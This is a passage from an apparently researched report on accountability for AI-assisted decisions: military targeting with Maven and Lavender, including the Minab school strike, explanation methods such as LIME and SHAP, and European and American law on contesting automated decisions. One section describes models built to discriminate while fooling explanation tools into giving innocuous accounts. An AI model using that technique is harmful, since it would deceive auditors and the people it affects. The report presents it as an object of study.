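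To meet the test, she needs to know the tool's measured performance, but not how a neural network turns an image into the label "truck". According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, but a reasonable commander who knew those figures would have treated a detection in fog as a reason to look again.

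### Responsibility for subordinates

Under the rules on command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, a commander is responsible for a subordinate's breach of the law if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and she did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. She must also make sure that her troops know their obligations.

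Software is not a subordinate in this sense, because it has no legal duties and nobody can discipline it. The doctrine does not hold a commander responsible for Maven's errors as it would for a soldier's crimes. If she approves a strike herself, she is responsible for her own decision. Articles 86 and 87 become relevant when her staff use the tool badly.

Suppose a general sees from the logs that his targeting officers approve every recommendation within ten seconds and never open the images. If they then recklessly bomb a clinic, he had enough warning and should have stopped them. He would need to know little about the software except that it makes mistakes.

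However, the doctrine applies only if somebody below the commander committed a breach. If each officer acted reasonably on the information he had, there may be no crime for the general to answer for, even if he ran a headquarters in which such mistakes were likely. His superiors could still dismiss him for running it badly.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the total at 175 or more. The school shares a block with buildings that the Revolutionary Guards' navy used. Just Security, a website on national security law, describes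 those buildings as a lawful target.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but on 18 September Bloomberg published an account of it from officials who had taken part. Torpey summarises that account, as does Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, because the officials described a series of preventable failures, and overreliance on AI was only one of them.

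The best-supported finding is that the intelligence was out of date, as two sources had already told Reuters (2026) in March. American databases had listed the site as military for years, and the school stands on land that was once part of the compound. In Bloomberg's account, walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people preparing targets.

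The Pentagon had also removed people who might have caught the mistake. On Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, it had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff worked on many targets at once, and Maven had cut the work of drawing up and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the file on Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

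Whether any software gave a warning is disputed. Three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account if that platform was Maven, but both could be true if it was separate software. In that case, the staff who were waiting for Maven to warn them could have found the warning in the other platform.

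It is also unclear whether people or software selected the school as a target. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. These accounts could be reconciled if software proposed the site from a database entry that people had failed to correct for seven years.

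An inquiry could settle the question without looking inside a model, by using logs that show when the site entered the target list, who or what added it, and who approved it. Better image recognition might not have helped, because a program can correctly detect a building without identifying it as a school.

### Negligent or reckless

The day before Bloomberg published, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the building deliberately, without checking thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school. It called this failure "beyond mere negligence" and said the United States had acted with "recklessness" (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026).

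A negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, while a reckless person knows of the risk and goes ahead anyway. If CNN's sources are right that officials dismissed repeated warnings, the mission's description of the conduct as reckless fits. It fits less well if the staff sincerely believed that Maven had checked the file, and a forum would then have to ask why they believed it. Someone could have found out what Maven checked by asking Palantir one question before the war, and if nobody at headquarters asked, that was at least careless.

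The mission's finding would not be enough to convict anyone. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. The mission also made its finding about a state, while a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular officer knew, and different people held the relevant knowledge. The analyst knew about the playground, the people who cut the civilian harm teams knew that fewer specialists would review targets, and the officers who approved the strike may have known neither. Semafor notes that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

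In March, Human Rights Watch called for the United States to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The inquiry makes officers answer to their superiors. But more than 120 members of Congress have also asked how the military limits civilian deaths and what part AI plays in choosing targets, and they cannot question the report because they have not seen it.

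### Who checks the data

Palantir is the system integrator for Maven, which means it combines other firms' models and the customer's own data into one working product. Checks can easily be missed under this arrangement. The people who maintain the database may assume that users check the age of an entry, users may assume that the software does, and the integrator may consider the data the customer's responsibility.

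Palantir's reply may therefore accurately describe its contract. Blame depends more on whether the company told Maven's users that the system did not check for stale intelligence, and whether the Pentagon made sure they understood. Neither has published enough to show whether it did so. After the strike, Palantir added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible earlier, but doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because doing so would discourage people from making them.

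Software can do a basic check on the age of intelligence without AI, by comparing the date of the last image review with today's date. It must use the review date rather than the date of the last edit, because a clerk can update a file without looking at a new photograph. If thousands of files are old, staff will get used to clicking past warnings, which is what CNN's sources describe.

A stricter design would keep a target off the list until a named person had recorded which recent evidence they had examined. This would have slowed targeting on the first day of the war. The commander would have had to decide openly how much checking to give up for speed, and a forum could later have asked the commander to justify that decision.

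### Standards for human judgement

Several governments and alliances have adopted a phrase for the part that people must play. An article from 2026 in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares them and treats these versions as current:

- The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023.
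- The United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight", in Joint Service Publication 936, version 1.1, of November 2024.
- NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, in principles it adopted in 2021 and revised in July 2024.

All three phrases depend on the word "appropriate", and none specifies how long a commander should spend on a recommendation or which evidence she should see for herself. The Cove calls them "siblings" because the same law of war underlies each, but says they imply different procedures, training and audits.

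The American directive also covers less than its wording suggests. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but does not clearly cover software that recommends a target to a person who then orders a separate missile strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike illustrates this, since people apparently approved it.

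The UN talks may leave out the same systems. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would exclude Maven. For now, a commander who uses such a tool is accountable mainly under the ordinary law on attacks.

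### Ninety seconds

The Cove's article describes one decision from the commander's point of view. At 2:47 a.m. she receives a recommendation from a model supplied by an allied country. The target is one of seven on a list, and allied analysts she has never met have spent sixteen hours studying its pattern of life. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. She has ninety seconds to decide, and her legal officer has thirty seconds to advise her.

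The commander asks him whether they are working to the ally's standard or to Australia's. He answers after two seconds. She checks with the allied analysts and authorises the strike, which goes as planned. The writer, who claims experience of such rooms, says the commander was lucky to have invented the right procedure on the spot.

The number on the screen is less informative than it looks. If the tool is well calibrated, about six in every hundred recommendations with that score are wrong. If all seven targets had the same score and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be

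1 − 0.94^7 ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. But she can't discover in ninety seconds whether the tool is well calibrated, or whether 0.94 is its confidence that the object is a truck or that the driver is a fighter. The score may also take no account of how old the data is. A tool could be 94% confident that a building matches its file when the file itself is years out of date.

She can't review the analysts' work either, because she would have to get through sixteen hours of observation in ninety seconds, 640 times faster than they did. She can only ask short questions that somebody can already answer. The Cove proposes that legal officers work through a script of five questions. Four are about the strike, and the fifth is what the officer would want to know if he had ten more seconds. Five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each, so most of the work has to happen earlier.

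| Question during the ninety seconds | Work that makes a quick answer possible |
|---|---|
| Is the target lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI? | Analysts check it separately and record when they did so |
| Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate? | Staff estimate who will be nearby at that hour |
| Where did the recommendation's data come from? | The integrator makes the software display the source and age of the data, and any recent change to the model |
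| Do Australia's own rules allow the strike? | Lawyers compare the ally's rules with Australia's before the deployment |

The article also suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. This would take a few seconds and leave a useful record. A weaker proposal is for staff to tag a target if the model's training data was suspect. The tag would only add paperwork and a later review, and the strike would still go ahead. Requiring a second officer's approval for the most doubtful recommendations would be safer. The Cove proposes this for strikes with a high risk to civilians.

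The article ends with a reminder that officers can refuse. Refusing can endanger people if the target is about to fire on somebody, so a commander may reasonably accept more uncertainty then. Commanders rarely need to decide within ninety seconds whether to strike a building that has stood in the same place for years. At Minab, decisions were fast largely because the planners wanted to hit so many targets on the first day.

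### Reviews and training before deployment

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 repeats this duty. Reviewers can spend months examining test results and documents, which a commander authorising a strike can't do. Lawyers still debate whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review, and whether it needs another when the developer updates, retrains or replaces the model.

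The Cove calls for rules on when to repeat the legal review. It cites the American government's break with Anthropic on 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran campaign began, which showed that a military can lose a supplier at short notice. The case for such rules is strong, because a new model may fail on different targets from the old one, and a commander's experience with the old one could then mislead her. But some developers update their software every few weeks, and a full legal review each time would be impractical. A military could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and call in the lawyers if the error rates changed.

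Commanders also need to practise on cases where the tool is wrong, because experiments show that telling people about a tool's accuracy does not make them good at catching its mistakes. The Cove proposes a course for officers on authority over AI-derived targets and admits that training changes even more slowly than doctrine. The problem was already visible in Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

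### Two accounts of Lavender

How officers checked recommendations from Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, is disputed because outsiders cannot see those checks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had relied on Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before approving it, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

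The Israel Defense Forces acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said such systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the report's figures "baseless in fact".

If both of Abraham's figures were right, the list would have included about 3,700 people the system had wrongly marked. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target, so a good average accuracy would not satisfy it. The 20 seconds are weaker evidence on their own, because they might be enough for a final signature if another analyst had already spent a day on the file, and far too few if nobody had.

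Logs could largely settle the dispute, as with UnitedHealth's reviewers. If the system was wrong one time in ten and analysts rejected almost nothing, they were not verifying its output. The Cove concludes that Israel's procedure was either inadequate for the pace of the war or too poorly documented to withstand an independent review. Even if the army's account is correct, its officers would struggle to prove it.

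### Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting say that it makes strikes more accurate and so protects civilians. In November 2026 Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, published one of the few attempts to check this against a record of real strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition models arrived in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. It compared strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

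| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the earlier rate of deaths per strike had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike. Maven was meant partly to find more targets and to find them faster, so the increase in strikes is at least consistent with its use.

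The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either part. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised the death toll without any AI. The totals are small enough for a few bad strikes to alter the rate, and Airwars counts alleged strikes and minimum deaths because the military does not publish a full record. Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence the AI reduced harm, is sound. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so evidence of any benefit would be hard to find.

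The military may not have the information commanders need. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, quotes a spokesperson as saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without a record of which strikes used AI, commanders can't learn how often Maven's recommendations have led to civilian deaths, which is the error rate they most need. Recording the tool and its version for each strike would take little effort, and could be done in the review that The Cove proposes after each AI-derived strike.

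Maven's part in one earlier attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The detection could not identify who was in the vehicle. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker called Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, and never released the results.

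## What people affected by a decision need in order to contest it

Barakat never learned what the military's second review had found, so he had little to argue against. People denied a loan, a job or a welfare benefit because of an AI system can face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They need the reason for the particular output that affected them, in a form they can challenge. The system's overall error rate doesn't help them much. An applicant who is told only that her score was too low has nothing to dispute. If she is told that she was rejected for having worked only three years, and she has in fact worked for five, she can prove it.

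### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, by their years of work, and approves the loan if the result is at least 120. Maria earns £30,000 and has worked for three years, so she scores 90. Daniel earns £10,000 and has worked for ten years, so he scores 100. The lender refuses both and does not tell them the rule. A real model might use hundreds of inputs and have no rule that fits in a sentence, but with a simple rule we can compare each explanation they might be given with the actual rule.

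Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by imitating the model near one case. The software makes many altered copies of Maria's application, runs each through the lender's model, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies most like her. If the copies vary evenly around her real figures, the formula is

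score ≈ 90 + 3 × (income − 30) + 30 × (years − 3)

An extra £1,000 of income adds three points to Maria's score because the lender multiplies her income, in thousands of pounds, by her three years of work. An extra year adds 30 points because her income is £30,000. She is 30 points short, so she could get the loan by earning £10,000 more or working one more year. Daniel is 20 points short, and an extra £1,000 or an extra year would each add 10 points to his score, so he could get it by earning £2,000 more or working two more years.

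| | Maria | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 × 3 = 90 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Points per extra £1,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Points per extra year | 30 | 10 |
| Extra income that would win the loan | £10,000 (40 × 3 = 120) | £2,000 (12 × 10 = 120) |
| Extra years that would win the loan | 1 (30 × 4 = 120) | 2 (10 × 12 = 120) |

Both applicants get correct advice, but neither formula describes the lender's rule. Maria's formula would give Daniel 90 − 60 + 210 = 240 points, twice the pass mark, although he scored 100. Daniel's formula would give Maria 230 points instead of 90. The lender's rule multiplies years of work by income, so the value of a year depends on the applicant's income, while a linear formula gives every year the same value. If Maria and Daniel compared their letters, they might suspect the lender of valuing her years of work three times as highly as his, although it had applied one rule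 to both. A lender that did favour one group could use the same explanation as an excuse.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, another popular method. SHAP explains why a score differs from a baseline, normally the average score of a reference group. It uses a technique from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For simplicity, suppose the baseline is one typical applicant, who earns £20,000, has worked for four years and scores 80. Maria scores ten points more. SHAP changes the typical applicant's figures to Maria's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each change on the score.

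| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of years |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | (30 − 20) × 4 = +40 | (3 − 4) × 30 = −30 |
| Years first | (30 − 20) × 3 = +30 | (3 − 4) × 20 = −20 |
| Average | +35 | −25 |

Maria's income counts 35 points in her favour and her short career 25 points against her, which adds up to the ten-point difference. If the lender instead compares her with a typical successful applicant, who earns £40,000, has worked for four years and scores 160, her income and her short career each count 35 points against her. Both calculations are correct, so whether her income counts for or against her depends on which comparison the lender chooses.

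Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The lender could tell Maria that she would have got the loan if she had earned £40,000, without having to reveal its rule. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. Maria would also have qualified with one more year, or with an income of £35,000 and six more months. Wachter and colleagues prefer small changes and suggest offering several, but only Maria can say whether £10,000 or a year is the smaller change for her. The advice also holds only while the rule stays the same, so if the lender raises the pass mark to 150 next spring, Maria could wait a year and be refused again.

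### Explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. One data scientist described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

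The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. Agreement was much higher for photographs, where LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. This is a problem for applicants, because lenders use explanation methods mainly on complex models. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

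Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Maria's LIME weights and SHAP figures differ, and both are correct. Disagreement matters more when the person who chooses the method has an interest in the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to dispute, and it has many to choose from. On a standard German dataset of loan applicants, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

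The bank can also change the explanation by changing the model. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same medical data. The models' predictions matched 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A bank could choose between two equally accurate models partly by the explanations they produce, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had done anything improper.

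### Explanations that hide discrimination

Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used records of American defendants, crime figures for American communities and the German loan data to build models that made decisions about real people purely by race or sex. LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations for these models. This can happen because both methods test a model by running altered cases through it, and the model may treat those cases differently from real applicants.

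*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods explain them more consistently, and treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust. Consistency would spare applicants some confusion, but they could not tell whether two methods agree because both are right or because somebody trained the model to make them agree.

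Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator, which could submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Maria cannot run such a test because she sees only one decision.

For Maria, a counterfactual has an advantage over a list of weights because it can be checked directly. If the lender says that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, a regulator could test that by running one more application through the model. A claim that income "contributed 35 points" means nothing until somebody states the baseline. But a true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. The lender might tell Maria about her income without mentioning that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

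### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 generally forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The main exceptions are decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those cases, she can ask for a human to intervene, put her own case and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

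Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues noted in 2022 that the regulation mentions "an explanation" of a decision only in its preamble, which lacks the binding force of its articles. They expected the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question, and it largely did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. The court had already decided in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't avoid these duties by arguing that its client made the final choice.

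The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. In Maria's case, that could mean a counterfactual or a short list of local weights.

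The word "actually" in the judgment may be a problem for lenders that rely on LIME, because a formula that only approximates the model is weak evidence of the principles the lender applied. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the model itself is at least a fact about the model. The judgment doesn't prescribe a method, so courts will have to decide in later cases how rough an approximation can be.

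Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company can't refuse access just by claiming this. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule. This is a reasonable compromise, but the customer may have to rely on an official's reading of information she isn't allowed to see.

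Article 22 fits the triage case poorly because a nurse made the decision. She may have relied on the tool heavily enough for the SCHUFA ruling to apply, but the patient would have to argue that. Article 86 of the AI Act fits better. It applies when a person makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The patient can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86's practical effect depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

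The article does not expressly require an explanation of why the system produced its output. A hospital might argue that it complied by telling the woman that the tool rated her case low urgency and the nurse accepted the rating. She would then know whom to complain about, but not that the absence of chest pain had lowered her rating. A doctor would need to know that to say the rating was medically wrong.

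### Secret scores in American courts

The United States has no general right of this kind. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but people who challenge a government's use of a secret score usually have to rely on the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure. Two well-known cases had different outcomes.

In 2013, Wisconsin police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him as high risk, and the judge saw its scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated the program's weighting of each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

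The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information that went into his COMPAS score, which came from public records and his answers to a questionnaire. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court ruled that a COMPAS score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that future reports must warn judges about the program's secrecy and other limits.

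Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on low scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The program's supplier kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers, so neither could recalculate a score. The district also said that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, which gave it a reason to delay correcting mistakes. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district later agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

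Loomis was like an applicant who can confirm that the lender recorded her income and years correctly but does not know how it uses them. She could catch a typing error, but not a mistake in the multiplication, and she could not object that multiplying the two figures is a bad way to judge borrowers. The Houston judge took mistakes in the calculation seriously, which seems the better view of what accuracy requires. But his ruling has less legal force because he was a trial judge ruling at an early stage, and the case never reached a verdict. The scores also mattered more in Houston, where someone could lose a job because of them, than in Loomis's case, where the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence anyway.

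Wisconsin's warnings are a weak substitute for disclosure, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know which scores are wrong. Houston's settlement is a more useful model. The judge there pointed out that the company could keep its secrets if the district stopped using the scores for dismissals. The organisation that chose a secret product then bears the consequences of that secrecy.

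In his June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone argues that companies often present secrecy as technical complexity. He suggests asking what harm each disclosure would do, since a company can publish its error rates without revealing any code. He also doubts the common objection that applicants would game a system they understood. If Maria gets a better-paid job to qualify for her loan, she is also more likely to repay it.

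Cofone's main example is UnitedHealth and its program nH Predict. In March 2026 a court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over internal policies, training materials, employees' performance records and information about how its AI review board works. He notes that a Senate investigation had already found that the rate at which the company refused to cover care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the system was in use. The plaintiffs say few patients appealed. A right to contest a decision does little for people who are too ill to use it or don't know they have it.

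### Reasons that the law recognises

A faithful explanation of a model can still leave out what a person needs to contest a decision. If a county refuses a woman food assistance, an explanation might tell her that "income" had the largest weight in the model. But the law sets an income limit for each household size, so she also needs to know which limit the county applied and what income it used for her household.

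*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) examines the notices that California's counties send to people who apply for CalFresh, the state's version of the federal food assistance programme. The notice often contains the only explanation an applicant sees. The researchers used a language model to translate the programme's rules into formal logic, and a separate program to check whether the reasons in a notice were consistent with those rules. They tested this on 50 cases from the state's published appeal decisions and found notices that looked reasonable to a human reader but did not satisfy the law.

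A failed check shows that the county's stated reasons do not justify refusing the benefit, which the applicant can argue at a hearing, but it does not prove that she deserved the benefit. All 50 cases had already gone to appeal, so they don't show how common faulty notices are. The method also depends on the language model translating the rules correctly. But the approach is promising because it checks the reason that the county is legally committed to, and the checking program can identify which rule the notice breaks.

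### Dependence on the state and on experts

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk argues that explanations of individual decisions can give people less power than they appear to. A counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have changed the decision, helps her get what she wants but also gives the organisation influence over how she lives. A loan applicant might stay in a job she hates for another year because the lender told her to. The stakes are higher when the government gives the advice. Pamuk imagines an algorithm telling parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or accepted mental health treatment. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

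Most people depend on an expert to interpret explanations that list a model's most important factors, and that expert often works for the company that built the system. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, published a great deal about a tool that predicts which children are at risk of maltreatment. Researchers used the material to argue about whether the tool was racially biased, and they still disagree. Pamuk observes that the county never defended its choices in a public forum that the affected families could easily reach.

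Her alternative is close to the justifiability that Babic and colleagues propose. She argues that officials should publicly defend the whole system, including what they designed it to achieve, how they trained it, and who gains and loses from it. She points to the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. The algorithm used each school's past results, which no student could have changed, so a counterfactual would have been pointless. When the government explained its choices, the public protested, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

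This argument is convincing about unfair policies. It helps much less when a parent's file contains another family's police record. A public defence of the system would not reveal that mistake, but a short account of the facts behind her score might. People would also still need experts to measure how a grading algorithm treats state schools, and others may dispute the results, as they did in Allegheny County. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals widen people's options and that public scrutiny should supplement legal challenges. Individual complaints can also supply evidence for a public campaign, since a pattern of unfair refusals is easier to notice when each person has received a reason.

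### Reviewing the reasoning behind official decisions

American courts already review officials' decisions, but they concentrate on procedure. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* traces this habit to the early twentieth century, when judges could not evaluate how a federal commission set railway rates, so they checked whether it had held hearings and had enough evidence. The article argues that interpretability research might one day let courts examine the reasoning itself. For example, an agency that uses AI to help write a regulation must consider the public's comments on its proposal. Experts might be able to tell from the model's internal activity whether it had really considered an alternative a commenter suggested, or whether its stated reasons were a pretext.

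Judges would check that qualified people had done a suitable analysis of the model's activations, much as they now do with scientific evidence. The article calls the idea speculative and concedes that interpretability may never fully explain how large models reason. Anthropic's investigators regarded their own readings of a model's activations as weak evidence, so a court would be mistaken to rely on such readings today. Inspecting a model also reveals little about an official who read its recommendation and then decided for her own reasons.

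Another of the article's proposals needs no scientific advance. If an agency had documented its system thoroughly and an independent auditor had verified this, courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable, and a challenger would have to identify a specific flaw. This would save courts a lot of work, but it could be hard on an individual claimant, because a system can pass an audit and still be wrong about her. She could use the agency's documentation as evidence, but she would probably need a lawyer and an expert to make sense of it.

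The article also suggests testing the reasons a system gives against its behaviour in similar cases, as an auditor can by rerunning a triage case with chest pain added. If a notice gave the claimant's income as the reason for refusal, a court could order the agency to rerun the claim with an income below the limit. If the system still refused the claim, the notice would be at best incomplete, and the claimant and the judge could see that without understanding the model.

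## What courts need in order to assign fault and compensation

A court that finds something wrong with an official decision can usually order the agency to decide again. A new decision would not help the woman from the emergency department, whose heart is already damaged. She wants compensation, and the legal rule she sues under determines how much a court must understand about the triage tool before it can order someone to pay.

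Linking the tool's low rating to the damage is the easier part of her case. Some rules also require her to show that an earlier mistake, such as training the tool on too few women, led to the low rating. That is much harder to prove because it depends on how the model produced the rating.

### What each rule requires

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) compares the main routes to compensation by what a victim has to prove. The table applies these routes to the triage case and adds vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs.

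| Rule | What the patient must prove, besides her injury | What the court must understand about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The supplier or hospital took too little care, and this caused the injury | Its known error rates and limits, the precautions available, and whether better care would have changed her rating |
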